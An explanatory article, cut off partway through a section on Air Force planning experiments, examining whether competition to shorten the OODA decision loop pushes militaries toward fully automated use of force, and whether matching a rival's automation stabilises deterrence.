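# The race to automate military decisions: the OODA-loop argument and deterrence by matching

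## Decision cycles, human control and deterrence: the basic terms

The OODA-loop argument is that competition will push armed forces to hand more and more of their decisions to machines. It is named after a cycle of four steps (observe, orient, decide, act) that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd (1927–1997) thought every combatant repeats throughout a fight. On this view, a force that gets through the cycle faster can disrupt a slower opponent's decisions and win. Machines get through much of the cycle faster than people, so a military that suspects its rival of automating even slightly more must automate as well, and the rival, reasoning the same way, must follow.

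Two questions remain. The first is whether fear of a faster rival actually pushes militaries to full automation, in which machines carry out the whole cycle, including the decision to use force, and people only set goals and rules beforehand. The second is whether matching a rival's level of automation, or what a military believes that level to be, produces a stable standoff or makes war more likely, including a war that neither government chose.

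### Boyd's loop

Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre briefly at the end of the Korean War, taught air tactics for six years and later helped to design American fighters. The loop grew out of his design work. Robinson's *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?* traces it to the 1974 test dogfights of two prototypes, the YF-16 and the YF-17; Boyd turned to the air combat of the Korean War only afterwards. Until about the late 1960s, designers had concentrated on a fighter's ability to gain energy, which roughly means flying higher and faster. According to Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010), Boyd argued in a briefing completed in August 1976 that a fighter must also lose energy quickly and, above all, switch quickly between gaining and losing it. He called these abrupt switches "fast transients". A pilot with an attacker on his tail can use one to make the attacker overshoot.

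In the same briefing, Boyd began to extend the idea beyond dogfights. He kept extending it for the rest of his life, chiefly in "Patterns of Conflict", a talk on military history that grew from ninety minutes to more than four hours. Early versions of the talk relied heavily on the Korean War. According to From Balloons to Drones' *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Boyd used the loop to explain why Sabres had shot down so many Soviet-built MiG-15s for each Sabre lost (the usual figure is ten to one), and the example did much to spread the theory.

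Boyd wrote very little of this down formally, and Brown and Osinga (2025) note in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, an edition of his lectures, that many readers have had to infer what he meant. The main text is a set of slides, which Air University Press published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). The 1987 version of the slides mentions the loop by name repeatedly but lacks the famous diagram, which Boyd added in 1995. The book's editor, Grant Hammond, states in an appendix that the loop does not appear in the 1987 version, but this is true only of the diagram.

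In observation, a person takes in information about the surroundings and the effects of their own last move. In orientation, they make sense of it by drawing on inherited traits, culture and past experience, and by taking new information apart and recombining it. They then decide on a course of action, which Boyd labelled a hypothesis, and test it by acting. The result feeds back into observation. Boyd called orientation the most important part because it shapes how a person does the other three. His 1995 diagram also links orientation directly to action, to allow for cases such as a practised pilot responding to a familiar threat without a separate decision.

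"Getting inside" an opponent's loop means confusing him as well as moving faster. Boyd's slide on the subject recommends a faster tempo "or, better yet," getting inside the opponent's cycle, and explains that quick and irregular moves look ambiguous to him. He cannot form a picture that fits what is happening, so his reply suits a situation that has already passed, and its failure makes him doubt his next reading as well. He overreacts to some threats and underreacts to others until his organisation breaks down. Boyd's formula was to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time", and the second half does not require speed, since a decoy that puzzles the enemy for a minute lengthens his cycle even if one's own stays the same.

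The popular version of Boyd's OODA loop keeps the emphasis on speed and drops most of the rest. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, sums up this oversimplification as "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, separates the "simple" loop from the "real" one, in which orientation is the most important stage, though some scholars find the real loop too abstract to test. The case for automation relies mostly on cycle time, the time from an observation to the effect of the action based on it. This is only part of what Boyd described, but it is the part that machines most obviously shorten.

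### A drone near a ship

In a hypothetical case, a warship's radar detects a small drone six kilometres away, closing at fifty metres a second. The crew has two minutes to respond. Radar and cameras observe the drone. Orienting means working out whether it is an armed drone, a stray survey drone or a decoy, and whether it is heading for the ship. A person or a machine must then decide whether to fire, warn or wait. Acting means carrying out that decision, for example by firing a gun.

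With a human in the loop, software may find the drone, classify it and aim the gun, but a person must approve each use of force. If an officer needs fifteen seconds to check each track, she has ample time to check one drone. If twenty arrive together, she can check only eight in the two minutes she has.

With a human on the loop, the software opens fire at the end of a countdown unless the officer stops it. Waiting for her approval no longer delays the defence, but if one of the twenty tracks is a rescue helicopter, she has to notice it before the countdown ends.

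The officer is out of the loop when she can neither approve nor stop the shot in time. She may have switched the gun to automatic an hour ago and gone below, but she can also be out of the loop without anyone changing a setting. A missile flying at three hundred metres a second covers the six kilometres in twenty seconds. If she needs fifteen seconds to understand the track, she has five left to object, and the gun has probably fired by then. With the same console and stop button, she is on the loop against a drone but out of it against a missile, so the degree of human control depends on the speed of the enemy's weapon as well as the designer's intentions.

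Human control can also weaken when operators trust the software too much. An officer who has seen it get a thousand tracks right may approve the next one at a glance. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can make approval by a human in the loop a formality.

Automation also differs by stage. A force can automate observation and leave orientation and decision to people, as the Soviet Union did in its nuclear early warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts a 1983 episode in which the Soviet warning system, Oko, indicated an incoming American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and reported this to his superiors.

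But automating some stages changes the position of the people who remain. Suppose the ship's whole cycle takes sixty seconds: forty to detect and classify, fifteen for the officer's approval, and five to shoot. Better software cuts the forty seconds to five. The cycle now takes twenty-five seconds, and the officer seems to have lost no control because she still approves every shot. But her approval now takes up three-fifths of the cycle instead of a quarter, so anyone who wants to save more time will try to shorten that stage next.

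Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, notes that Boyd's model fitted a duel between two pilots, whereas a large force contains many operators in loops of different paces. A ship's gun may operate without a person while the admiral who sent the ship there takes a day to make a decision. Any reference to "full automation" should therefore specify which loop it covers, because fully automating a gun is far short of fully automating a fleet, and even further short of letting a machine decide to begin a war.

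### What counts as an autonomous weapon

American policy classifies a weapon as autonomous based on whether it can select targets itself. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning has hardly changed.

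The directive's categories match the ideas of a human in, on or out of the loop fairly well, although it does not use those terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which puts the operator in the loop. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but operators are on the loop because they can step in and end the engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Such a weapon still counts as autonomous, so the ship's gun with a countdown is an autonomous weapon system under this definition, however closely the officer watches it. An autonomous weapon without such supervision leaves humans out of the loop.

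A weapon is semi-autonomous as long as an operator chooses what to engage, even if software finds, tracks, identifies and ranks possible targets, times the shot and guides the munition. The operator may also choose a group of targets. An officer who approves fire on a particular formation of twelve drones has selected a "specific target group", but approving fire on any drone of a certain model does not meet that definition, because the directive excludes types and classes of target. In Boyd's terms, a military can automate most of observation, much of orientation and nearly all of action without owning any autonomous weapons.

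The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including supervised systems that defend crewed platforms and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by engaging equipment rather than people. The gun against twenty drones fits this exemption almost exactly. American policy therefore already accepts that, in close defence, an attack can come too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

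### Deterrence and the two kinds of stability

The second question, whether matching is stable, belongs to the theory of deterrence, or how to persuade an opponent not to attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed. A fleet that reliably shoots down drones gives an enemy little reason to send them. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that the attacker would find unacceptable, whether or not the attack succeeds. This threat depends on having forces that can retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first strike, which is called second-strike capability. Nuclear powers get it from, for instance, submarines that an enemy cannot find.

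Faster machines, if they work, contribute fairly directly to denial, but it is harder to tell whether they strengthen or weaken punishment. Software that sifts sensor data quickly enough to track submarines or mobile missile launchers would weaken the other side's second strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the decisive factor is whether states trust their second-strike forces, because they have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear systems unless they doubt those forces. The argument is plausible, but the article concedes that the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist.

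Even defensive motives can start a race. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so those states respond in kind. Suppose country A automates its ships' guns because it fears country B's drones. B's planners see that their drones no longer deter A, and that the sensors and software behind A's guns could also direct an attack. B then automates too, which A takes as confirmation that its fear was justified.

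Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Suppose a government rates peace at 0, a war that it starts at −20 and a war that the enemy starts at −50, and let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to strike. Waiting is then worth −50*p*, so striking first looks better once *p* passes 0.4. If the enemy's new automation makes its first strike much worse, say −100, the threshold drops to 0.2, and a weaker suspicion is enough to make the government strike. Suppose the government then matches the enemy with automated defences that bring the −100 back to −50, while the enemy's own defences lower the value of starting a war from −20 to −40. The threshold rises to 0.8. But if both sides use automation mainly to strike harder and sooner, starting a war might be rated at −10 and suffering the first strike at −100, which lowers the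 threshold to 0.1. These values are made up, and no government has such a table, but they show that the effect of matching depends greatly on whether the matched machines protect or attack.

Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to keep adding or automating forces. Rivals can have crisis stability without it. Two rivals might have equal automated defences and retaliatory forces that neither can destroy. Neither gains by striking first, so a crisis between them is fairly safe. Yet each knows that the other's next software update might give it an advantage, so each keeps spending and cutting its decision time, perhaps including the officer's fifteen seconds. Matching has then helped crisis stability and harmed arms-race stability. The reverse is also possible. A treaty could freeze two forces at low levels of automation but leave both in exposed bases, where either side could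 destroy the other by striking first.

Both definitions concern what governments have reason to do, but a war can start without anyone having a good reason. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side's deliberate actions escalate a conflict in a way it did not intend, as when the other side mistakes a warning shot for the start of an attack. A flash war is a conflict that interacting automated systems start or widen before people can intervene. It could happen even in conditions of crisis stability, when neither government sees any gain in a first strike, because the weapons that exchange the first shots would be following rules that people had written for some other situation.

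## Why militaries fear a slightly faster rival

Robert Work, US deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, asked how the United States should respond if rivals "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help people decide, and the Terminators turn out to make decisions faster, "even if they're bad". He was asking whether a force could make worse decisions than its enemy and still win by making them sooner. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quotes Work in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scharre thought that, given the limits of AI at the time, people and machines together would make the best decisions, but machines alone would be faster.

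### The argument in four premises

At its strongest, the OODA-loop argument has four premises:

1. The situation changes while a force is deciding, so every decision is somewhat out of date by the time it takes effect.
2. The side with the shorter cycle time acts on fresher information, and its actions change the situation again before the slower side has finished deciding.
3. Once machines do everything else, human approval is the slowest step in the cycle.
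4. A rival may drop human approval.

If these premises hold, a force that still requires human approval will often respond to a situation that its rival has already changed. Whether it then loses depends on how much harm the delay does compared with the mistakes that approval prevents.

The first two premises come from Boyd and apply to the whole cycle. Robert Work told Joint Force Quarterly (2017) that the aim was to achieve effects on the battlefield faster, not just to decide faster. Two minutes of human approval hardly matter if a missile needs half an hour to reach its target. Approval is the slowest step only when the weapon acts almost at once.

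Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had recently seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed its gun without help, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," Kendall said. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, makes the broader argument that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to nearly zero but cannot do the same for a person's thinking, so a cycle with a person at the "decide" step still runs at human speed.

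The evidence that a rival would stop requiring human approval consists mostly of guesses about motives. Kendall expected America's adversaries to worry less about killing civilians and therefore to decide more quickly. (A Pentagon spokesman later said that Kendall had not proposed changing American policy.) At an event covered in the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Work said he thought authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act on their own because these keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, add that Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations and fear an American lead, and that their rulers fear their own soldiers. Some of these motives could instead lead a rival to keep human approval. For example, a ruler who distrusts his officers might well insist on approving more decisions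 himself.

But the argument requires only that a rival might drop human approval, and this possibility is hard to rule out. Work told Breaking Defense (2017) that one could guess a new Russian tank's capabilities by watching it on parade, but that how an adversary's AI really behaves would become clear only in battle. Likewise, an outside observer could not tell from photographs of a tank whether its software is set to wait for a human to fire.

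### How quickly a decision goes out of date

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Suppose that changes in the situation arrive at random, *r* per minute on average, and that any single change makes a pending decision useless. The chance that a decision still fits after a cycle of *T* minutes is then *e*^(−*rT*), where *e* is about 2.718. If changes arrive every ten minutes on average, *r* is 0.1, and a force with a twenty-minute cycle has a 14% chance that its decision still fits when it takes effect. The chance rises to 78% with a cycle of two and a half minutes and 95% with a cycle of half a minute.

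These could be the cycle times of a single force as it automates. At first, an officer's approval takes two minutes and everything else takes eighteen. Better machines then cut the eighteen minutes to half a minute. As on the ship with faster software, her share of the cycle grows, in this case from 10% to 80%. If the force then drops her approval, the whole cycle takes half a minute.

Most of the improvement in this example comes from faster machines, with the officer still in the loop. They raise the chance of a fitting decision by 64 percentage points, while dropping her approval adds another 17. The balance is very different in a slower or faster fight:

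| Average time between changes | 20-minute cycle, with approval | 2.5-minute cycle, with approval | 0.5-minute cycle, without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 96% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 78% | 95% |
| 1 minute | under 0.1% | 8% | 61% |

When the situation changes hourly, the officer's two minutes cost almost nothing. When it changes every minute, they ruin most of her decisions.

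At one change every ten minutes, the officer's two minutes of approval lower the chance of a fitting decision by 18% of what it would otherwise be, however fast the machines are. Her growing share of the cycle is therefore a slightly misleading measure of the harm she does. Dropping approval would raise the chance from 14% to 17% with the slow machines, and from 78% to 95% with the fast ones. Her superiors now have much more to gain by removing her, even though she is no slower than before.

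Now suppose the enemy also acts, and each cycle it completes changes the situation once more, on top of the change that happens every ten minutes anyway. If both sides keep approval and take two and a half minutes per cycle, each side's decisions fit the situation 29% of the time. If one side drops approval and cuts its cycle to half a minute, its decisions fit 78% of the time and its opponent's only about 0.5%. The slower side is then close to Boyd's picture of an enemy who always responds to a situation that has already passed. However, these figures assume that every move by either side upsets the other's plans. If only one move in ten does, the faster side's decisions fit 93% of the time and the slower side's 47%.

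The model can also be used to give a rough answer to Work's question about machines that are faster but worse. Suppose the officer's check catches some of the machine's errors. If the situation changes once every ten minutes, dropping the check helps only if unchecked decisions are right more than 82% as often as checked ones, leaving lateness aside. If it changes once a minute, they need to be right only about 14% as often. A force could therefore gain by making much less accurate decisions, but only if the fight is very fast and a wrong decision does no more harm than a late one. The second condition often fails. Firing too late at a missile may lose the ship, but firing at an airliner by mistake kills civilians, and deciding faster does not make up for that.

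Even two minutes is optimistic if decisions arrive faster than the officer can handle them. In an earlier essay in the same series, Hill and Gerras (2024) compare people in her position to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They argue that even small human delays will compound, because each later decision rests on older information. Suppose a decision reaches the officer every minute and she needs two minutes for each. After an hour, thirty are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait another hour. If the situation changes once every ten minutes on average, that decision then has about a 0.2% chance of still fitting it. She could take the newest first, but then she would never get to half of them.

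Hill and Gerras dispute the Pentagon's assumption that people and machines have different strengths and so must do better together than apart. They grant, for the sake of argument, that people have some advantage in judgment, but argue that officers under this much pressure will have no chance to use it. They expect officers to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the machine, or change its settings without permission, leaving a person in the loop only in name. This is plausible, but their evidence is an analogy with a sitcom and a few reports about targeting software in Gaza, which hardly justifies the claim that humans with AI will "almost certainly" not work in high-intensity war. Hill and Gerras themselves call for rigorous tests of whether machines can outperform human experts.

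### How much a slight edge is worth

A rival that drops human approval may be several times faster, but fear of a rival that is only *slightly* faster is harder to justify. In the model, a 10% edge in speed is useful but not decisive. If both sides keep human approval and every move counts as a change in the situation, the faster side's decisions fit the situation 32% of the time and the slower side's 26%.

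A contest formula of a kind that economists use makes the point more general. Let *s* be the faster side's speed divided by the slower side's, and let *k* stand for how decisive speed is. The faster side's chance of winning is

*s*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*s*<sup>*k*</sup> + 1).

If *k* is 0, speed is irrelevant and each side wins half the time. As *k* grows, the contest becomes more like a sprint, where even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. With a 10% edge (*s* = 1.1), the faster side wins 52% of the time at *k* = 1, 72% at *k* = 10 and 99% at *k* = 50. Someone who thinks a 10% edge will decide a war is implicitly assuming that *k* is very high.

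Repetition could produce a high *k*. With a 10% edge at *k* = 1, a side wins 52.4% of single exchanges, about 68% of contests decided by the best of 101 exchanges, and about 93% of those decided by the best of 1,001. To win 93% of single exchanges with the same edge, it would need a *k* of about 28. Boyd's cycle repeats throughout a fight, so small advantages might accumulate in this way. But the calculation assumes that each exchange is independent of the others, that neither side can break off, and that the slower side doesn't learn during the fight.

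A better version of the argument does not need a high *k*. A rival that is slightly more *automated* can be much faster. When the machines in the example needed eighteen minutes, dropping the officer's approval would have cut the cycle from twenty minutes to eighteen, making the force 11% faster. Now that they need half a minute, dropping it makes the force five times as fast, and even at *k* = 1 a side that is five times as fast wins 83% of the time. Removing the same approval has a larger effect on speed when the machines are faster. The Cipher Brief essay makes this version of the argument, putting the gap between a machine's cycle and that of a person with AI tools at "orders of magnitude".

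A military has little reason to be alarmed by a rival's slightly faster sensor or software update unless speed is extremely decisive. It has more reason for alarm if it suspects that the rival has removed the last human step from its decision-making, though this also depends on the kind of fight they are in.

### Missile defence and cyber defence

*k* is likely to be high when a fight has a strict deadline and nothing else can make up for missing it. Close-in missile defence comes nearest to this. If a missile covers the last six kilometres in twenty seconds, a defence that takes nineteen seconds may stop it and one that takes twenty-one will not, so a difference of about 10% in cycle time can decide the engagement.

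Navies have long accepted automated defences. In *Hyperwar*, Steel (2021) describes how Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships at close range, can select a target, assess the threat and fire by itself in its autonomous mode. Aegis, the larger air-defence system on American destroyers and cruisers, also has an automatic mode. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, Scharre said that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. On an American warship, people switch on the automatic mode, and the system can then detect and shoot down several incoming missiles without further help. He added that militaries have not used these modes widely in conflict, and that the Patriot missile defence system was involved in a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

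Future missiles may leave even less time. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, predicted that within a decade missiles would fly near the ground at several miles a second. At three miles (about five kilometres) a second, a missile would cover the last six kilometres in little more than one second, too little time for an officer to read the warning.

But the ship has to react before the missile arrives, and the enemy's decision cycle has little to do with that. An enemy admiral can deliberate for a week before ordering the launch, and the ship will still have only twenty seconds to respond. It needs an automatic gun whether or not the enemy has automated anything. Missile defence is thus good evidence that speed can be decisive and that human approval can take too long. It is much weaker evidence that a military must match its rival's level of automation,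 because the defence has to match the speed of the rival's weapons.

Cyber defence is closer to a race between two decision cycles. When a software flaw becomes public, attackers try to write code that exploits it while defenders try to repair it. The Cipher Brief essay draws on the Zero Day Clock, in which a coalition of security researchers tracks the average time from disclosure to the first observed exploit. That average fell to a year in about 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. Later in 2026 it is projected to fall to an hour, and by 2028 to a minute.

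AI tools have started to write repairs for the flaws they find and pass them to a person for review. Suppose the review takes a day. If exploits take a month on average to appear, the stale-information formula gives a 97% chance that none appears during the review. If they take a day, the chance is 37%, and if they take an hour, it is practically zero. The essay calls a review that felt prudent in 2020 "the step that ensures we lose" in some contexts.

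The figures probably exaggerate the danger somewhat, because the average time to first exploit leaves out flaws that attackers ignore and the forecast for 2028 extends a very steep trend. Still, the direction is clear, and people who disagree about automation elsewhere tend to agree about cyber. Scharre expects cyber warfare to adopt AI faster than any other kind because it has no physical logistics to slow it down. At the event the Daily Herald covered, Work ruled out giving machines lethal authority, but he made an exception to his general reluctance about automation for things that go "faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". The Cipher Brief essay also supports starting with cyber, because a compromised network is less final than a destroyed building. It recommends treating reversible actions differently from irreversible ones, and patching an isolated system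 differently from choosing whom to kill.

### From a ship's gun to a whole war

People who make the OODA-loop argument differ mainly over how much of war will come to resemble missile defence. Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, go furthest. They set out "hyperwar" in an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, which C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) covered. Husain and Allen define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so each cycle takes almost no time. This would extend full automation to nearly all of war, with machines making thousands of decisions without further human approval.

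Part of their case rests on numbers and coordination rather than the speed of each decision. Software is cheap to copy and does not tire, so a force would never run short of decision-makers, and the officer's queue of thirty decisions would not form. Machines could also coordinate many sensors and weapons at once, allowing a small force to gather at one point, strike before the enemy could reinforce it, and disperse. Husain and Allen think that by repeating this a small force could neutralise a much larger one. All of this is a forecast, which they support by describing what the machines would do, not by citing any trial. Husain also had a commercial interest in the idea, and his company's press published the book where the two men developed it.

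Some Chinese scholars have similarly hypothesised a battlefield "singularity", beyond which combat moves too fast for human decision-making, according to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Scharre told Rodriguez that machines now control only a narrow part of war, such as defending a ship against missiles, but that this part might grow until swarms of thousands of drones were reacting to each other along an entire front. People would watch like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but not to intervene in time. Scharre takes the possibility seriously, but he expects it to take several decades and thinks militaries have choices about how they get there.

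Hill and Gerras think that AI will surpass human decision-making in war sooner than expected and that the United States should lead in building machines that can make lethal decisions alone. They quote Kendall, who by then was secretary of the Air Force and much less uncertain than before: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall would let people supervise the AI but thought they would lose if they tried to intervene, so their supervision would amount to little more than watching.

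The Cipher Brief essay limits its claim to "a specific class of decisions" in which the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming the deciding factor. It says people should keep making decisions in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel, and it concedes that nobody yet has the evidence to trust most of the autonomous systems that militaries are fielding or considering. But it also says that keeping full human control against an enemy operating at machine speed "guarantees we lose". That may be true of patching a network against an automated attacker, but the essay gives much less reason to believe it of a land war. It also states flatly that America's adversaries are moving to machine speed faster than the United States, but cites no case of a rival military that has dropped human approval.

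Work never quite settled on an answer to his own question. According to Kendall, Work expected in 2016 that people working with machines would make better decisions than machines alone, at least for the near future. After leaving office, he told the Center for Public Integrity that no human could keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". But in 2021 he recommended that the military train officers to combine the best features of people and machines, according to Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"*. He predicted a "decisive advantage" for the side with the best algorithms, which are not necessarily the fastest.

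## When faster decisions do not win: objections and evidence from tests and wars

Most critics of the OODA-loop argument accept that a late decision is worse than a timely one, but they doubt that human approval is usually the delay that matters, or that a shorter decision cycle helps a force that has misread the situation. Trials since 2020 and the wars in Ukraine and Iran provide evidence on some of these doubts, although hardly any of the trials measured whether the faster side won.

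### Speed with the wrong picture

The first objection follows from Boyd's own claim that orientation shapes what a force notices and how it decides. A force with a wrong picture of the situation will look in the wrong places and act on what it finds there, and a shorter cycle makes it do so more often. Johnson argues that machine learning is weakest at orientation, because it fills gaps in the data with patterns from past cases, whereas a commander in a new situation has to guess at an explanation and revise it. He also cites Boyd's warning that cycles lengthen at higher levels of an organisation, and that the fast rhythm of the lower levels must fit inside the slower rhythm above them. A squadron that acts faster than its headquarters may therefore win engagements that no longer serve the plan.

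Daniels adds that the earliest moment to act is often not the best one. An ambush, for example, works because the ambushers wait. A force can also run through its own decision cycle so fast that it loses track of what the enemy is doing.

The best reply is that a fast force can still choose to wait, so it has more options than a slow one. It also gets more chances to correct its mistakes. Suppose a quick force reads the situation correctly 30% of the time and a careful one 60%, but the quick force completes ten cycles while the careful one completes two. If every reading is a fresh attempt, the quick force has a 97% chance of getting it right at least once, against 84% for the careful one. But if each force relies on the same map every time, right or wrong, the chances stay at 30% and 60% however often it tries. Repetition therefore helps when a force finds out soon after acting that it was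 wrong. A pilot who misjudges a turn finds out within seconds, but a staff that bombs the wrong building may not find out for days.

Some scholars doubt the OODA loop altogether. Johnson surveys critics who call it unoriginal, object to its borrowings from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, and see little use for it outside air combat, for instance in nuclear brinkmanship or a civil war. Its defenders answer that Boyd meant it as a helpful analogy, not a tested model. That seems fair to Boyd, but people who cite him to justify automation still need evidence that speed wins, which an analogy can't provide.

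### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond roughly to Boyd's four steps. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a radar track is a missile. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

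The difference shows up in a single shot. Let *F* be the harm of firing at an airliner by mistake and *W* the harm of holding fire when the track really is a missile. Firing is the better choice only if the chance that it is a missile exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *W*).

Suppose the software estimates that chance at 90%. A captain who considers *F* twice as bad as *W* has a threshold of 67% and should fire. If she considers it twenty times as bad, her threshold is 95% and she should hold fire. A better radar would not help her decide which ratio is right.

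Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration, and people to do best where both are lacking, as in strategy. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require hard judgments, so they need both people and machines. Targeting errors come from the opposite combination, clear orders and poor data, which leads the machine to carry out its orders in the wrong place.

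But the captain can exercise her judgment the day before the fight by setting the threshold that the gun will apply to every track. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede this, and note that such rules tend to concentrate authority at the top. Software might also learn from a commander's past choices to predict the next one, which would turn some judgment into prediction. That could work for decisions that recur often, but it would help much less with deciding whether to start a war, because no commander has a long record of such decisions.

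Their conclusion is also a weaker argument for requiring human approval than it first seems. They predict that AI will make people more important in war, and repeat the claim in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). But the work they have in mind includes setting goals, checking data and repairing software, as well as making decisions in battle. A military could employ thousands of people to do this work without having anyone approve individual shots.

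### Flights, stocks and targets

Most operations also involve moving things, which takes far longer than approving the move. If planning a strike takes sixteen minutes and the flight takes two hours, software that eliminates the planning time shortens the cycle by only 12%. If the aircraft is already circling overhead and its bomb needs half a minute to fall, the same saving shortens the cycle by 97%. Missile stocks also limit the benefit of faster decisions. A force with 3,000 missiles that fires one at each target will run out in ten days if it finds 300 targets a day, and in three days if it finds 1,000.

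The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 fits this pattern, although it does not prove the cause. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Al-Monitor (2026), citing figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day. The software had not become slower, but the Americans may have worked through a list prepared before the war, or been short of munitions, aircraft or worthwhile targets. Any of these would have limited the pace more than human approval did.

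Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that better information does not necessarily replace large numbers of weapons and may require more of them. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones to wear each other down.

Supporters of automation can rightly answer that planning becomes the bottleneck when a staff must direct hundreds of aircraft at once, and that software can speed up supply as well as targeting. But faster supply is little reason to remove human approval, since a military can automate its spare-parts warehouses without letting any machine decide to use force.

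### Decoys and forces that can wait

An enemy who cannot act faster than an automated system can still try to fool it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change the problem that the AI has learned to solve, or to corrupt its data. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, likewise lists spoofing and corrupted data among the reasons AI will not eliminate strategic surprise, even if it improves planning and short-term forecasts.

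Paint and netting are often enough to hide targets from automatic targeting. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven, the American military's main AI targeting programme, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Newer versions may well do better.

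Maven was thus about 71% as accurate as the analysts. In the earlier model, dropping a two-minute check breaks even at 82% when the situation changes every ten minutes and at 14% when it changes every minute. Maven falls between the two, so on these figures a force should keep the analyst's check in the slower fight and might drop it in the faster one, unless a mistake could mean striking a civilian vehicle.

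Supporters of automation reply that people fall for decoys too, and that a machine can compare more sensors than a tired officer can. But a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy until someone fixes the program, while officers may not all fall for the same trick. A fast system may then fire all its ammunition at decoys before anyone notices.

A force can also escape the deadline by becoming harder to hurt. Spare aircraft, dispersed bases and thicker concrete all reduce *W*, the harm of holding fire in the formula for the captain's threshold. If *F* and *W* are both 100, she should fire once she is 50% sure. If *W* falls to 10, she can wait until she is 91% sure, and waiting usually brings more information. Such protection is expensive and does little for a ship that one missile could sink, and repeated attacks can wear down even a resilient force. But where it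 works, a military can respond to a faster rival without matching its speed.

### Software against pilots

In fighter combat, where Boyd began, software has beaten a human pilot in simulation. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished its AlphaDogfight Trials with a match between an experienced F-16 pilot and a Heron Systems program that had beaten seven other teams' software. The program won all five dogfights. It had exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have, and it took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid pilots to practise. The result therefore does not show how much the program's win depended on fast decisions rather than precise aiming, perfect information or tactics that risked a collision.

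DARPA and the Air Force then put similar software in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 with safety pilots aboard. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, while engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code. In September 2023 it flew close-range manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot. The organisers did not say who won. The flights showed that the software could fly a real aircraft within safety rules, but not that it would win a real fight. DARPA moved on to a programme on combat beyond visual range between several aircraft, where each side has only a partial picture of the other.

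### The DASH experiments

Planning is slower than a dogfight and depends more on judgment, so it is a harder test of whether machines can decide faster and better. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies built planning tools and worked with military personnel on simulated battles. The Air Force said that in the first experiment the tools made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

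The second took place in Las Vegas in July. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that six companies and a team of Air Force engineers had two weeks to write software that chose the best available weapon for a target. Their tools could draw on aircraft, Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons.

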